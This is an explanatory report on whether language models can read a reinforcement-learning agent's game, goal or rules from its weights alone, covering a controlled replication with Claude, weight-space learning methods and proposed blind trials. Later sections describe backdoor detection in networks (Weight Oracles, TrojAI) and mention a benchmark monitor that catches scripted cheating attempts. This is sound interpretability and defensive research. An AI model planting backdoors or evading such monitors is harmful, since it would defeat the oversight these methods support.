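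Language models can work out much more from a network's weights when the network is simple enough. In another experiment, Astra wrote a Breakout network itself, using only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 later translated that network into ordinary programs without running it. Even with no information about the game, they produced programs that matched the network's outputs in every possible board position. Both models recognized that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid, and Claude also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

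That network was unusually easy to read because each unit in use had one clear job and acted like a switch. PPO leaves almost every weight nonzero and can spread one calculation over many units. Kundu's controlled repeat with Claude used ordinary PPO-trained networks, whose inputs come from console memory and don't form a picture of the screen.

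## The replication with controls: what was read and what was guessed

Astra's four correct answers can't show how often this kind of reading works, or how much of a correct answer comes from memory. Kundu investigated both by repeating the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks. In the experiments on reinforcement-learning policies, Claude had to name an Atari game, name a control task, and explain and repair a policy that failed.

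### Grading rules and controls

Before the first prompt of each experiment, Kundu wrote down which names would count as correct and how many correct attempts would count as success. Only the last line of each reply counted, so Claude got no credit for mentioning the right game as a runner-up or for naming two games.

Claude made five attempts at each trained network, each in a new conversation. An Atari game counted as read if Claude named it in at least 3 of the 5 attempts, and in no more than 5 of the 15 attempts on the other three networks. Without the second condition, a reader that always answered "Breakout" would have been counted as reading Breakout.

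Kundu didn't deposit the rules with a third party, so readers have to trust the dates. The rules also covered only the grading, so they couldn't prevent a design mistake in the second experiment.

One control used untrained networks, with weights still at their random starting values. Every prompt allowed the answer "untrained / random weights" in the same wording. Claude recognized all eight untrained policy networks in the naming experiments. If it had named a game for one of them, it would have been answering from its priors.

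The untrained networks were easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to games. PyTorch, the software Kundu used, by default draws a layer's starting weights from a range of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With eight inputs, no starting weight exceeds 0.354 in size, and Claude cited limits like this one. Another untrained network had offsets of exactly zero, which training would have changed. The control therefore shows that Claude doesn't name a game for every list of numbers, but Claude could still be guessing when it sees signs of training.

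The other control used copies of the trained networks with their hidden units in a different order. Each unit kept its own incoming and outgoing weights, so each copy computed the same function as the original. Kundu confirmed this on 4,096 random inputs.

### Atari games from console memory

All four Atari networks take in the 128 bytes of the console's memory and choose among 18 actions, so a network's size doesn't indicate which game it plays. The bytes don't form a picture, so the method that worked on the 10-by-10 grids can't be used here. Kundu told Claude the address of each byte and the name of each action, but gave no list of possible games.

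| Game | Correct attempts | Correct on reordered copies | Average confidence | Network's score | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 84% | −0.97 | −20.3 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 65% | 28.7 | 0 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 56% | 27.5 | 1.45 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 17% | 908.8 | 272.3 |

Claude was right in 14 of 20 main attempts. Someone who knew the four games and guessed among them would average 5. Claude was more confident here when it was right, averaging 71% on correct answers and 23% on wrong ones.

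Freeway could be read from the output layer. Six of the 18 actions include "up", and all six had positive offsets, from 0.076 to 0.126. Favoring these actions fits a game about crossing a road.

Claude identified Pong and Breakout in two steps. It first looked for the bytes with large outgoing weights, which in the Breakout network were bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103. Kundu separately calculated the size of each byte's weights, and the results almost exactly matched the bytes Claude had singled out.

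Claude then compared the byte numbers with maps of Atari memory that it remembered from its training. AtariARI, a research project, had published lists of what particular bytes store in each game. In Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 its vertical position. In Pong, byte 51 holds the height of the player's paddle. Claude explicitly cited a known memory layout in 18 of the 30 replies in this experiment.

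The first step is reading the network, and the second is recall. Claude completed only the first for Ms. Pac-Man. It found that bytes 1 to 3, 18, 42, 47, 116 and 118 stood out, but did not recall a map that fit them. Over seven attempts, including those on the reordered copy, it answered Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each.

The same model had named Pac-Man every time in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, where the inputs formed a labeled grid. The comparison is imperfect because the games and networks differ, but it suggests that Claude depends heavily on a picture or a remembered map.

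The Breakout weights also contained information missing from Claude's remembered map. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude had to write Breakout networks from scratch, and it recalled byte 72 as the paddle's position. The trained network's six most heavily weighted bytes include byte 70 but not byte 72. When Kundu later let Claude test its networks and see records of play, Claude found that byte 72 lags behind the paddle, that byte 70 works better, and that bytes 103 and 105 give the ball's direction. An analyst who ignored the map and asked why the trained network relied on bytes 70, 103 and 105 would have been investigating the right bytes, although the weights alone wouldn't have revealed what those bytes store.

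### Control tasks with extra inputs

The second experiment used four standard tasks from Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm. In MountainCar it drives a weak car up a hill, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions:

| Task | Inputs | Actions |
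|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 |

Anyone who knows these numbers can identify the task without reading any weights. Kundu therefore padded all four networks to the same size, using inputs that were always zero and extra actions that duplicated existing ones. Kundu didn't tell Claude about the padding.

The first version had 8 inputs and 4 actions, the same as LunarLander, which Kundu acknowledges was a design error. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, counting those on reordered copies. It got 7 of the 20 main attempts right, but 5 of those were on the LunarLander network, where its default answer was correct. When it was wrong, its average confidence was about 82%.

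Claude often found contrary evidence and explained it away. In the padded CartPole network, action 2 did the same thing as action 0, and action 3 the same as action 1, so training had given each pair almost equal outputs. Claude noticed the pairs in every CartPole attempt but mistook them for LunarLander's two side engines.

The other two correct answers were for MountainCar, where one input had weights as large as 17 and no other input had a weight above 0.8. Claude inferred that this input must have a tiny range, like the car's velocity, which stays between −0.07 and 0.07. At full speed, a weight of 17 contributes only about 1.2. Kundu had also rescaled this network's inputs during training and folded the rescaling into the first layer before saving the network, which may explain much of the large weight.

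A second version had 10 inputs and 5 actions, a size that none of the four tasks uses. But an agent in the multi-agent game simple_adversary does have that size, and Claude named that game in 21 of 28 attempts. Claude was right in 6 of the 20 main attempts and 1 of the 8 on reordered copies. Its confidence in wrong answers averaged 35%, lower than for the previous version.

All seven correct replies mentioned padding or unused inputs, and none of the 21 wrong ones did. Noticing the padding may not have produced the right answers, because the correct replies also used far more reasoning, and longer reasoning could have helped in other ways. They used 5,600 to 28,800 tokens (pieces of text), compared with about 2,000 for the simple_adversary answers. But one reply used a cue that explains how the padding could help.

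### Weights that training never changed

An input that is always zero keeps its starting weights, as with the cells that the agent never entered in the grid games.

PPO programs often start a layer with "orthogonal" weights. In Kundu's second version, each of the ten inputs had a list of 32 weights. At the start, multiplying any two of these lists number by number and adding the results gave zero. Training disturbs this for the inputs it uses. Here is an invented example with four inputs and four hidden units, where inputs 3 and 4 are padding:

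| | Starting weights | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.4, −1.9, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Input 3 (always zero) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Input 4 (always zero) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |

After training, inputs 3 and 4 still give $0 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. Inputs 1 and 2 give $0.72 - 1.14 - 0.15 + 0.14 = -0.43$. An analyst can therefore find the unused inputs even if their weights aren't especially small.

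In one attempt on the Acrobot network, Claude reasoned this way, counted six inputs that training had used, and answered "Acrobot". Claude got the count, a fact about the training environment, from the weights. This required knowing how PPO networks are usually initialized, but nothing about Acrobot. Claude relied on its memory of Acrobot only to get from six inputs to the name. If the task had been new, Claude could still have counted its inputs but could not have named it.

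The cue helps only if the reader looks for it. In all seven attempts, Claude missed that six of the ten inputs to the padded CartPole network were unused.

### Two failing policies and their hidden rewards

In the third experiment, Kundu gave Claude the weights of two policies that never succeeded. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. Ordinary training had produced a policy that acted almost at random, which gave Claude nothing to diagnose, so Kundu retrained it with a reward of +10 per unit of distance moved to the right. The new policy pushed right at every step and never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes.

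The altered LunarLander reward did not penalize hovering, and it penalized coming to rest as much as crashing. The policy trained on this reward hovered until time ran out and also failed in all 1,024 episodes.

Claude received the standard description and source code of each task, all the weights, and a recording of one failed episode. Kundu told Claude that the policy was failing and asked for an explanation and a set of edits, without mentioning the altered reward.

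Claude's explanations of the behavior were correct. In the MountainCar network, it found that the output layer always favored pushing right, and it noted that the engine is weaker than gravity on the slope. For LunarLander, all five replies said that the policy holds the lander's vertical speed at zero and barely responds to its height. Kundu checked this by measuring the policy's preference for the main engine, which changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed and by only 2.0 for each unit of height.

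Claude never guessed, in ten replies, how Kundu had altered the reward. Kundu says this "was not knowable from the prompt". Claude also wasn't asked what the reward had been, so the ten misses don't show how well it would have answered. The documentation it received included the usual MountainCar reward of −1 per step, which would encourage a reader to assume that training had used it.

The two altered rewards would have been hard to infer for different reasons. In MountainCar, the progress rewards over an episode, before discounting, add up to ten times the car's net movement to the right. Reaching the flag would have earned at least 9, while the car in the recorded failure earned less than 3. So the altered reward still favored reaching the flag, but the policy collected only the small gain available immediately. An analyst who described the policy perfectly might have guessed that the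 experimenter rewarded pushing right, because that would explain the policy's behavior better than the true reward does.

The LunarLander policy, on the other hand, seems to have learned what its altered reward favored. Claude treated hovering as a defect because Kundu had presented it as one. Without that information, an analyst might have described the agent as hovering competently and guessed that landing was penalized. But many rewards can explain one policy, and a reward for keeping vertical speed at zero would also fit this one.

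Although Claude said nothing about the rewards, all five of its MountainCar edits raised the success rate to at least 99.9%, and its best LunarLander edit raised it to 85.6%. But a successful repair doesn't show that Claude understood the old network. In every MountainCar edit, Claude made one hidden unit compute $\tanh(1000v)$, where $v$ is the car's velocity. This value is close to 1 when the car is moving right and −1 when it's moving left, even at low speed. The edited network then pushes the car in whichever direction it's already moving, which is a well-known solution to MountainCar.

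For LunarLander, Claude rebuilt from memory a landing program that comes with Gymnasium. That program lands successfully in 80.3% of the same episodes. In nine of the ten edits, Claude switched off the units that training had produced, and in the tenth it overrode them. Astra's repair of the car at the ramp also added a separate path through the network, but Kundu notes that this path switches off after the ramp and the trained network then controls the car.

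### Why reordering the hidden units tested little

Claude correctly named the Atari game for 6 of 8 reordered copies and 14 of 20 originals, which are similar rates. Kundu concluded that this control was close to trivial, so the result is not strong evidence that Claude understood what the networks compute.

Claude reads the printed weights one input or one output at a time. Suppose byte 99 has weights of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4 to three hidden units. Reordering the hidden units might change that line to 0.4, 0.9, −0.1, but the line keeps the same numbers and overall size, and it still belongs to byte 99. Reordering also moves the connections between hidden units, but Claude's method hardly uses them.

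A control can make this kind of reader fail only if it changes the lines the reader relies on. Kundu suggests putting the memory bytes in a random order and telling the reader, or retraining the network from a different random start. After shuffling, the ball's position might be input 12, and the AtariARI map would be useless. To recognize Pong, Claude would then have to use the rest of the network, such as how the large inputs combine to move the paddle. Retraining would test whether the reading depends on accidents of a particular network. Kundu trained only one network per game.

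Ahmed ran a control of this kind by reordering an image classifier's outputs, and it showed that Claude was naming the classes from memory. When Ahmed instead scrambled the weights within each layer, the classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, but Claude still named the familiar image collection as its best guess, with 45% confidence.

Another option is to rescale the hidden units. The networks in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) use units that pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the size of each input's weights but not the network's behavior. Crayton rescaled the units, changed their order and added unused ones. The language model that read the networks did no worse on these versions than on the originals. Kundu couldn't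 have rescaled the Atari networks this way, because their units use tanh, which flattens out for large totals.

### Naming a game and stating a rule

Kundu notes that Claude could have named any of 60 or more Atari games. Picking one of 60 takes about six bits, or the answers to six yes-or-no questions. A few heavily weighted bytes can supply that much to a reader who knows how the bytes map to games. Once the reader has identified the game, they can recall its controls, rules and scoring.

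A reader who names the game correctly can still be wrong about the reward the network was trained on. Kundu's training program replaced every positive Atari reward with +1 and every negative one with −1. In ordinary Breakout, bricks in higher rows are worth more points, but this network earned the same for each brick it hit. The grading rule checked only the name, so it would count "Breakout" as correct even if the reader went on to describe the usual scoring.

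In the Ms. Pac-Man attempts, Claude found a list of important bytes, as it had for Breakout, but scored zero because it couldn't connect them to a game. If the game had been one that Kundu invented, even a perfect list would have scored zero. A fair test of an unnamed game would have to grade the statements themselves, such as which inputs matter and how each one changes the agent's moves.

A familiar name can also lead the reader to misinterpret evidence. Once Claude had settled on LunarLander, it interpreted CartPole's paired outputs to fit that guess. Astra did something similar with the Turing Institute's three new games. When the rule has no name, fitting the evidence to a familiar one always gives a wrong answer, and the reader may discard evidence that would have helped.

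Language models can read rules without names under easier conditions. Crayton tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open-weight model, on networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated game against an opponent. In each round, both players choose between two actions, such as cooperating and defecting. A network's strategy is a small set of states, each with an action and a next state for each move the opponent can make. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states.

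The model had to write out these states from the weights, without tools. Crayton compared each answer with the network's behavior for every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, and 62 of 66 answers matched on all of them. In another task, the model had to give the network's action after each of 15 short histories. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 attempts, including 10 of 12 on unnamed, randomly generated strategies. In the two failures, it gave the right actions shifted by one position.

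Crayton graded names separately, and the model got them right in only 30 of 36 attempts. Most of its success therefore came from working out what the network does.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can state an unnamed rule from weights alone, but the rule is the network's own strategy. Crayton didn't ask the model to infer what the network had been rewarded for or what opponents it had faced, and none of the networks was trained by reinforcement learning. Some came from a program that converts a strategy into weights, and others were trained on recorded examples of the strategy. A simple search that was given the number of states also recovered all eight strategies from 256 observations of each network's behavior.

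A reader who has worked out an agent's strategy must still infer the rules of its world. Suppose an agent has learned an invented game in which it moves a paddle to catch green balls and avoid red ones, and the episode ends after it touches three red balls. A careful reader might work out from the weights that the paddle moves toward one kind of object and away from another. If the reader can assume that the agent plays well, they can reasonably guess that red balls are bad for it. But if the agent never sees how many it has touched, the limit of three may have left no recognizable trace in the policy, and because the game is invented, the reader can't fill in the limit from prior knowledge of the game.

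## Training many agents with randomly drawn goals or rules

When an experimenter invents a game, such as the one with red and green balls, the analyst has no famous name to recall. But one invented game provides only one test, and the analyst may share the experimenter's ideas about what makes a sensible game. A program that draws goals and rules at random avoids both problems, and two families of environments already include such a program.

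### How a program writes a goal

XLand, which DeepMind built, is a collection of simulated 3D worlds in which up to three players move around and carry objects. Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, assembled its goals from about 200 yes-or-no statements, such as "I am holding a purple sphere". Each statement applies a relation (near, on, seeing or holding) or its negation to players, objects or floors. The program joins statements with "and" to make an option, then joins options with "or" to make a goal:

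$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

One goal of this form is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The player gets a reward of 1 for every time step in which every statement in at least one option is true. There are more than $10^{18}$ goals with three options of three statements each.

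Different formulas can define the same reward. "See a purple sphere or don't see one" gives reward at every step, and so does "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one". A grader therefore has to compare rewards rather than wording. The XLand paper defines a distance the grader could use, which is the share of all true-or-false combinations for which one goal gives reward and the other doesn't. Suppose the true goal is "hold the purple sphere" and the analyst answers "hold the purple sphere near the yellow one". These goals involve two statements, which have four true-or-false combinations. The rewards differ only when the player holds the purple sphere away from the yellow one, so the distance is 1/4. The answer "be near the yellow sphere" has a distance of 1/2 and deserves no credit, because an unrelated answer would do as well.

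XLand itself is not public, but XLand-MiniGrid, which has a similar system on a flat grid, is. The program that Nikulin and colleagues wrote builds each task backward. It draws a goal, then rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on. It also adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects and make nothing useful. Here is one task that the program drew:

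| Entry | Objects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Red circle, green circle | Gives reward when the two are on neighboring tiles |
| Rule | Blue pyramid, purple square, red circle | Turns the first two into the third when they are side by side |
| Distractor rule | Purple square, yellow circle, a useless object | Does the same, which makes the task impossible |

The agent has to put the pyramid down beside the square, pick up the red circle that appears, and put it beside the green circle. If it puts the square beside the yellow circle instead, it loses the square and can't make a red circle until the next reset.

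Ten colors and seven shapes give 70 objects. A rule of this type has two ingredients and a product, so if all three differ there are $\frac{70 \times 69}{2} \times 68 = 164{,}220$ such rules. A task can contain up to 18 rules. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a large dataset for reinforcement learning, lists four ready-made collections of a million tasks each. Tasks in the simplest collection have no chain of rules leading up to the goal.

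### One agent for each task

Researchers normally use these environments to train one agent on many tasks. The XLand agent trained on 700,000 games and received its current goal as part of its input. An XLand-MiniGrid agent must discover its goal and rules by experiment. In both cases the goal changes from task to task, so it can't be stored in the weights.

To test whether goals can be read from weights, an experimenter needs to draw a task separately for each agent and train the agent on only that task, starting from new random weights.

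Brown and Young's 298 maze agents are the closest existing example of such a population, and their code and data are public. The goal objects came in three colors and four shapes. Only 12 of the agents were trained on a single goal with no other object in the maze. The rest had a second stage of training, a worthless second object, or both. Brown and Young measured preferences only through behavior, so someone who inferred an agent's goal from its weights could check the result against both the agent's training and its choices.

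Training larger populations seems feasible. Brown and Young trained each agent for 3 million steps per stage, and Nikulin and colleagues report training speeds of millions of steps per second. At one million steps per second, training 60,000 agents for 3 million steps each would take 50 hours, assuming many small runs are as efficient as one large one.

The random draw can also give away information about the goal. An XLand-MiniGrid task includes only the objects it uses and a few distractors. If an agent's world contains nothing yellow, a separate input for yellow would keep its starting weights, like Kundu's padded inputs. An analyst could then rule out every yellow object without reading anything about the goal from the network. A test of goals should therefore put the same objects in every agent's world and vary only the reward.

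Some rules would probably be easier to read than others. An agent trained on the task in the table should learn to carry the pyramid to the square and then the red circle to the green one. A reader who identified both behaviors could guess that the first produces the red circle, since that behavior would otherwise be pointless. But a well-trained agent doesn't need to pick up the square, so its policy may look the same whether or not the yellow circle would ruin the task.

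### Readers trained on other networks

An experimenter who has many agents and knows the goal of each can train a second network to predict an agent's goal from its weights, then test it on agents that weren't used in training. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research of this kind, which treats the weights of trained networks as data. It divides the research into studying the structure of weights, learning compact descriptions of them, and generating new ones.

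A network works the same with its hidden units in any order, as in Kundu's reordered copies. This is an obstacle because a layer of 32 units has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders, and a reader trained on one order may not work on another. Researchers can design the reader so that the order makes no difference, or train it on many reordered copies. Han and colleagues also mention methods that probe each network, which avoids matching up the units. Probing an agent, however, means feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs, which is close to watching its behavior.

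*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) tests a question much like the four-object one on image classifiers. Atkinson retrained the last 400,000 weights of a small classifier 60,000 times, each time to pick out one class chosen at random from 1,000. A reader then had to name the class from the retrained weights. At first, its top ten guesses included the right class for 47% of new networks. After the reader was trained on reordered copies, up to 400 per network, this rose to 86%, and its first guess was right 71% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

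The reader did much worse on networks that differed from its training examples. When a network had learned to pick out two classes, the reader's top two predictions were both right only 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also reordered the units in one layer without moving their connections to match, which should make a network's behavior essentially random. Accuracy dropped but stayed far above chance, so the reader was relying partly on patterns in the weights that have little to do with what the network computes.

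In another of Atkinson's experiments, small recurrent networks learned an unnamed rule for which strings to accept. Some accepted any string made only of the letter "a", while others accepted only such strings of even length. A reader needed more than 100,000 examples to learn to distinguish the two kinds of network well, even though there were only two rules.

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) designed readers that use a reinforcement-learning policy's weights to predict how well the agent will do on unfamiliar levels, rather than what goal it pursues. For CoinRun, they trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each and scored each one on 500 new levels. One type of reader treats the weights as an image. The other receives only summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and variance. These might reflect how thoroughly an agent has trained, but they probably couldn't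 distinguish an agent that seeks pyramids from one that seeks stars, because neither goal requires larger weights.

Patterns in a policy's weights may also have little to do with reward. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) compares a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning with a second network trained to imitate it. The first layers of both reflect the structure of the robot's body, most prominently the hips and waist. The second network learned by imitation, so this pattern comes from the movement itself.

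A classifier trained to read agents can also succeed through a shortcut. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* describes a classifier trained to tell whether a policy came from a sparse or a dense reward. The two training methods produced value tables with numbers of very different sizes, so the classifier could have told them apart by size alone. The researchers therefore showed it only the policies' choices of action.

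*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights and answer questions about them in words. The researchers first asked it to calculate a transformer's output. When it had to calculate a whole block in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which a reader can reach while ignoring that block's weights. When ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and the language model only multiplied by one set of weights at a time, accuracy rose to 99% on unfamiliar networks.

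Next, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons, using about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate but harmless oddities. They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers and which none of the training networks had. Given one clean network and one with a standard backdoor, the reader rated the backdoored network as more suspicious 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a mixed test with four kinds of backdoor, it did so 81% of the time. A hand-built detector did slightly better than the reader on the standard kind in that test (93% against 89%) but no better than chance on two others. A reader first trained to simulate networks scored 73% on the mixed test, so that practice didn't help overall.

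A goal reader would likewise have to recognize goals that were not in its training data. But Kabra's reader detected only that something was unusual about a network, not what the network was for, and none of the networks it read were agents. When set to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged one in five clean networks.

Like a probe, a trained reader learns what to look for from labeled examples. Ahmed points out that its success isn't evidence that a general-purpose model could do the same without that training. A reader that picks from a fixed list of goals can't output a goal that isn't on it. One remedy is to have the reader predict color and shape separately, train it on agents that seek red crosses and blue rings, and test it on agents that seek red rings.

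### Planted changes and hidden backdoors

Several recent benchmarks test general-purpose language models on networks that someone has secretly altered. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent plants two or three bugs in a public network, changing at most 3% of its weights. Another agent receives the altered network without any hint that something is wrong. This second agent has 25 minutes and can run the network up to 50 times. Its score is the share of the lost performance it restores.

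Across 42 networks, GPT-6.2 Astra restored 80% on average, while most of the 19 models tested restored between 10% and 38%. The agents usually located the bugs but often undid correct repairs that hadn't yet improved the score. Gemini 4 Neon went from 25% to 83% when it had two hours, so a blind trial with a short time limit could seriously underestimate what an analyst can do. Debugging is easier than reading a goal in one respect, because a solver can check whether a repair improves performance, while an analyst who guesses "the pyramid" from weights alone gets no such feedback.

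*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes a task in which language models name a network's training environment from its weights. The models may use numerical tools but may not run the network, and the benchmark reorders the network's hidden units. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the ten reading tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. Those tasks are very different from one another (one is working out what a round of fine-tuning taught a model), so the averages don't show how often either model named the right environment. The benchmark's monitoring would be useful in a blind trial, because it flagged 28 of 29 scripted ways of cheating and the sandbox blocked the other.

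Nobody appears to have published a blind trial in which analysts try to identify a reinforcement-learning agent's goal. The closest equivalent is TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on detecting whether a network contains a backdoor. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), competing teams developed detectors using labeled networks, and the organizers ran the detectors on a second, hidden set. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours and adjust to their scores, the organizers kept a third set to check for overfitting.

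Some rounds used reinforcement-learning agents. *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023) announced one that began with a single example agent. The US standards institute, NIST, has published the final test set as part of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The set consists of agents trained in a grid world called Lavaworld, and a known percentage of them have backdoors.

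A detector in this competition only has to answer yes or no, whereas naming one of eight equally likely goals takes three times as much information. The detector also doesn't have to explain the backdoor. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) detects backdoors with a simple weighted sum of a network's weights, without identifying what triggers them. Reese and colleagues also report that detection was much easier when all the networks started from the same trained model, because a detector could examine how each one had changed. A trial of goal reading should therefore give each agent its own starting weights.

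### A trial with twenty agents

Suppose an experimenter puts the same eight objects in every room and trains twenty agents. For each agent, a program independently picks at random which object gives the reward. The analysts receive each agent's weights, the meaning of each input and output, and the list of objects. They must name one object per agent and hand in all their answers before seeing any results.

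An analyst who learns nothing from the weights will get $20 \times \frac{1}{8} = 2.5$ right on average. The probability of getting exactly $k$ right is

$$\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{20-k}$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of reaching each score by luck:

| Correct answers | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 6 | 3% |
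| 7 | 0.8% |

Six is a reasonable passing score. The same odds apply to answers based only on prior expectations, such as writing "gold coin" for all twenty agents. If ten groups take the test, each with its own twenty agents, the chance that at least one passes by luck rises to 27%, so the experimenter should report every attempt.

Twenty agents are enough to detect a strong ability but not a weak one. An analyst who is right 40% of the time will pass 87% of twenty-agent trials. An analyst who can rule out four of the eight objects and guesses among the rest is right 25% of the time and will pass only 38% of them. With eighty agents and a passing score of 16, the second analyst would pass 88% of trials, and someone guessing at random would pass about 4%.

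Some agents may not have learned the assigned goal, so the experimenter needs a second answer key that records which object each agent chooses when it can reach any of them. If five of the twenty agents prefer a different object from the assigned one, an analyst who correctly identifies every learned goal scores 15 on the key of assigned goals and 20 on the key of learned goals. Creating such mismatches on purpose would be useful, for example by training a separate batch of agents with the rewarded object always in the same corner. That batch needs its own list of possible answers, because adding "the corner" changes the odds of guessing correctly.

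A second group of analysts should see only recordings of the same agents' behavior. In ordinary rooms, this group would probably get nearly everything right by watching where each agent goes. If the analysts with the weights got 12 right, their result would show that the goal can be read from the weights, but also that watching works better. The comparison would be more useful if each recording stopped before the agent's path singled out an object. Those conditions are closer to a real inspection, where the situation that matters may not have come up yet.

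Both groups judge the same agents, so the informative cases are those where only one group is right. Suppose there are nine such cases, and the group with access to the weights is right in eight. If the two methods were equally good, that group would do at least this well about 2% of the time.

Two more comparisons would take little extra work. The experimenter could give some analysts networks with scrambled weights. If those analysts still beat chance, they must be getting the goals from something else, such as file names. The experimenter could also write a simple script in advance that picks the object whose inputs have the largest weights. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose and repair faults in image networks, uses fixed scripts in this way to find out what the agent adds.

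The same design works for rules. All the agents would have the goal of putting the red circle beside the green one, but for each agent the program would draw one of eight pairs of ingredients for making the red circle. An agent must combine the right pair to earn any reward, so its weights have to reflect that pair somehow. In a second version, the program would instead draw which of eight objects ruins the purple square. If well-trained agents never move the square, analysts of their weights may do no better than chance, which is 2.5 correct answers out of 20.
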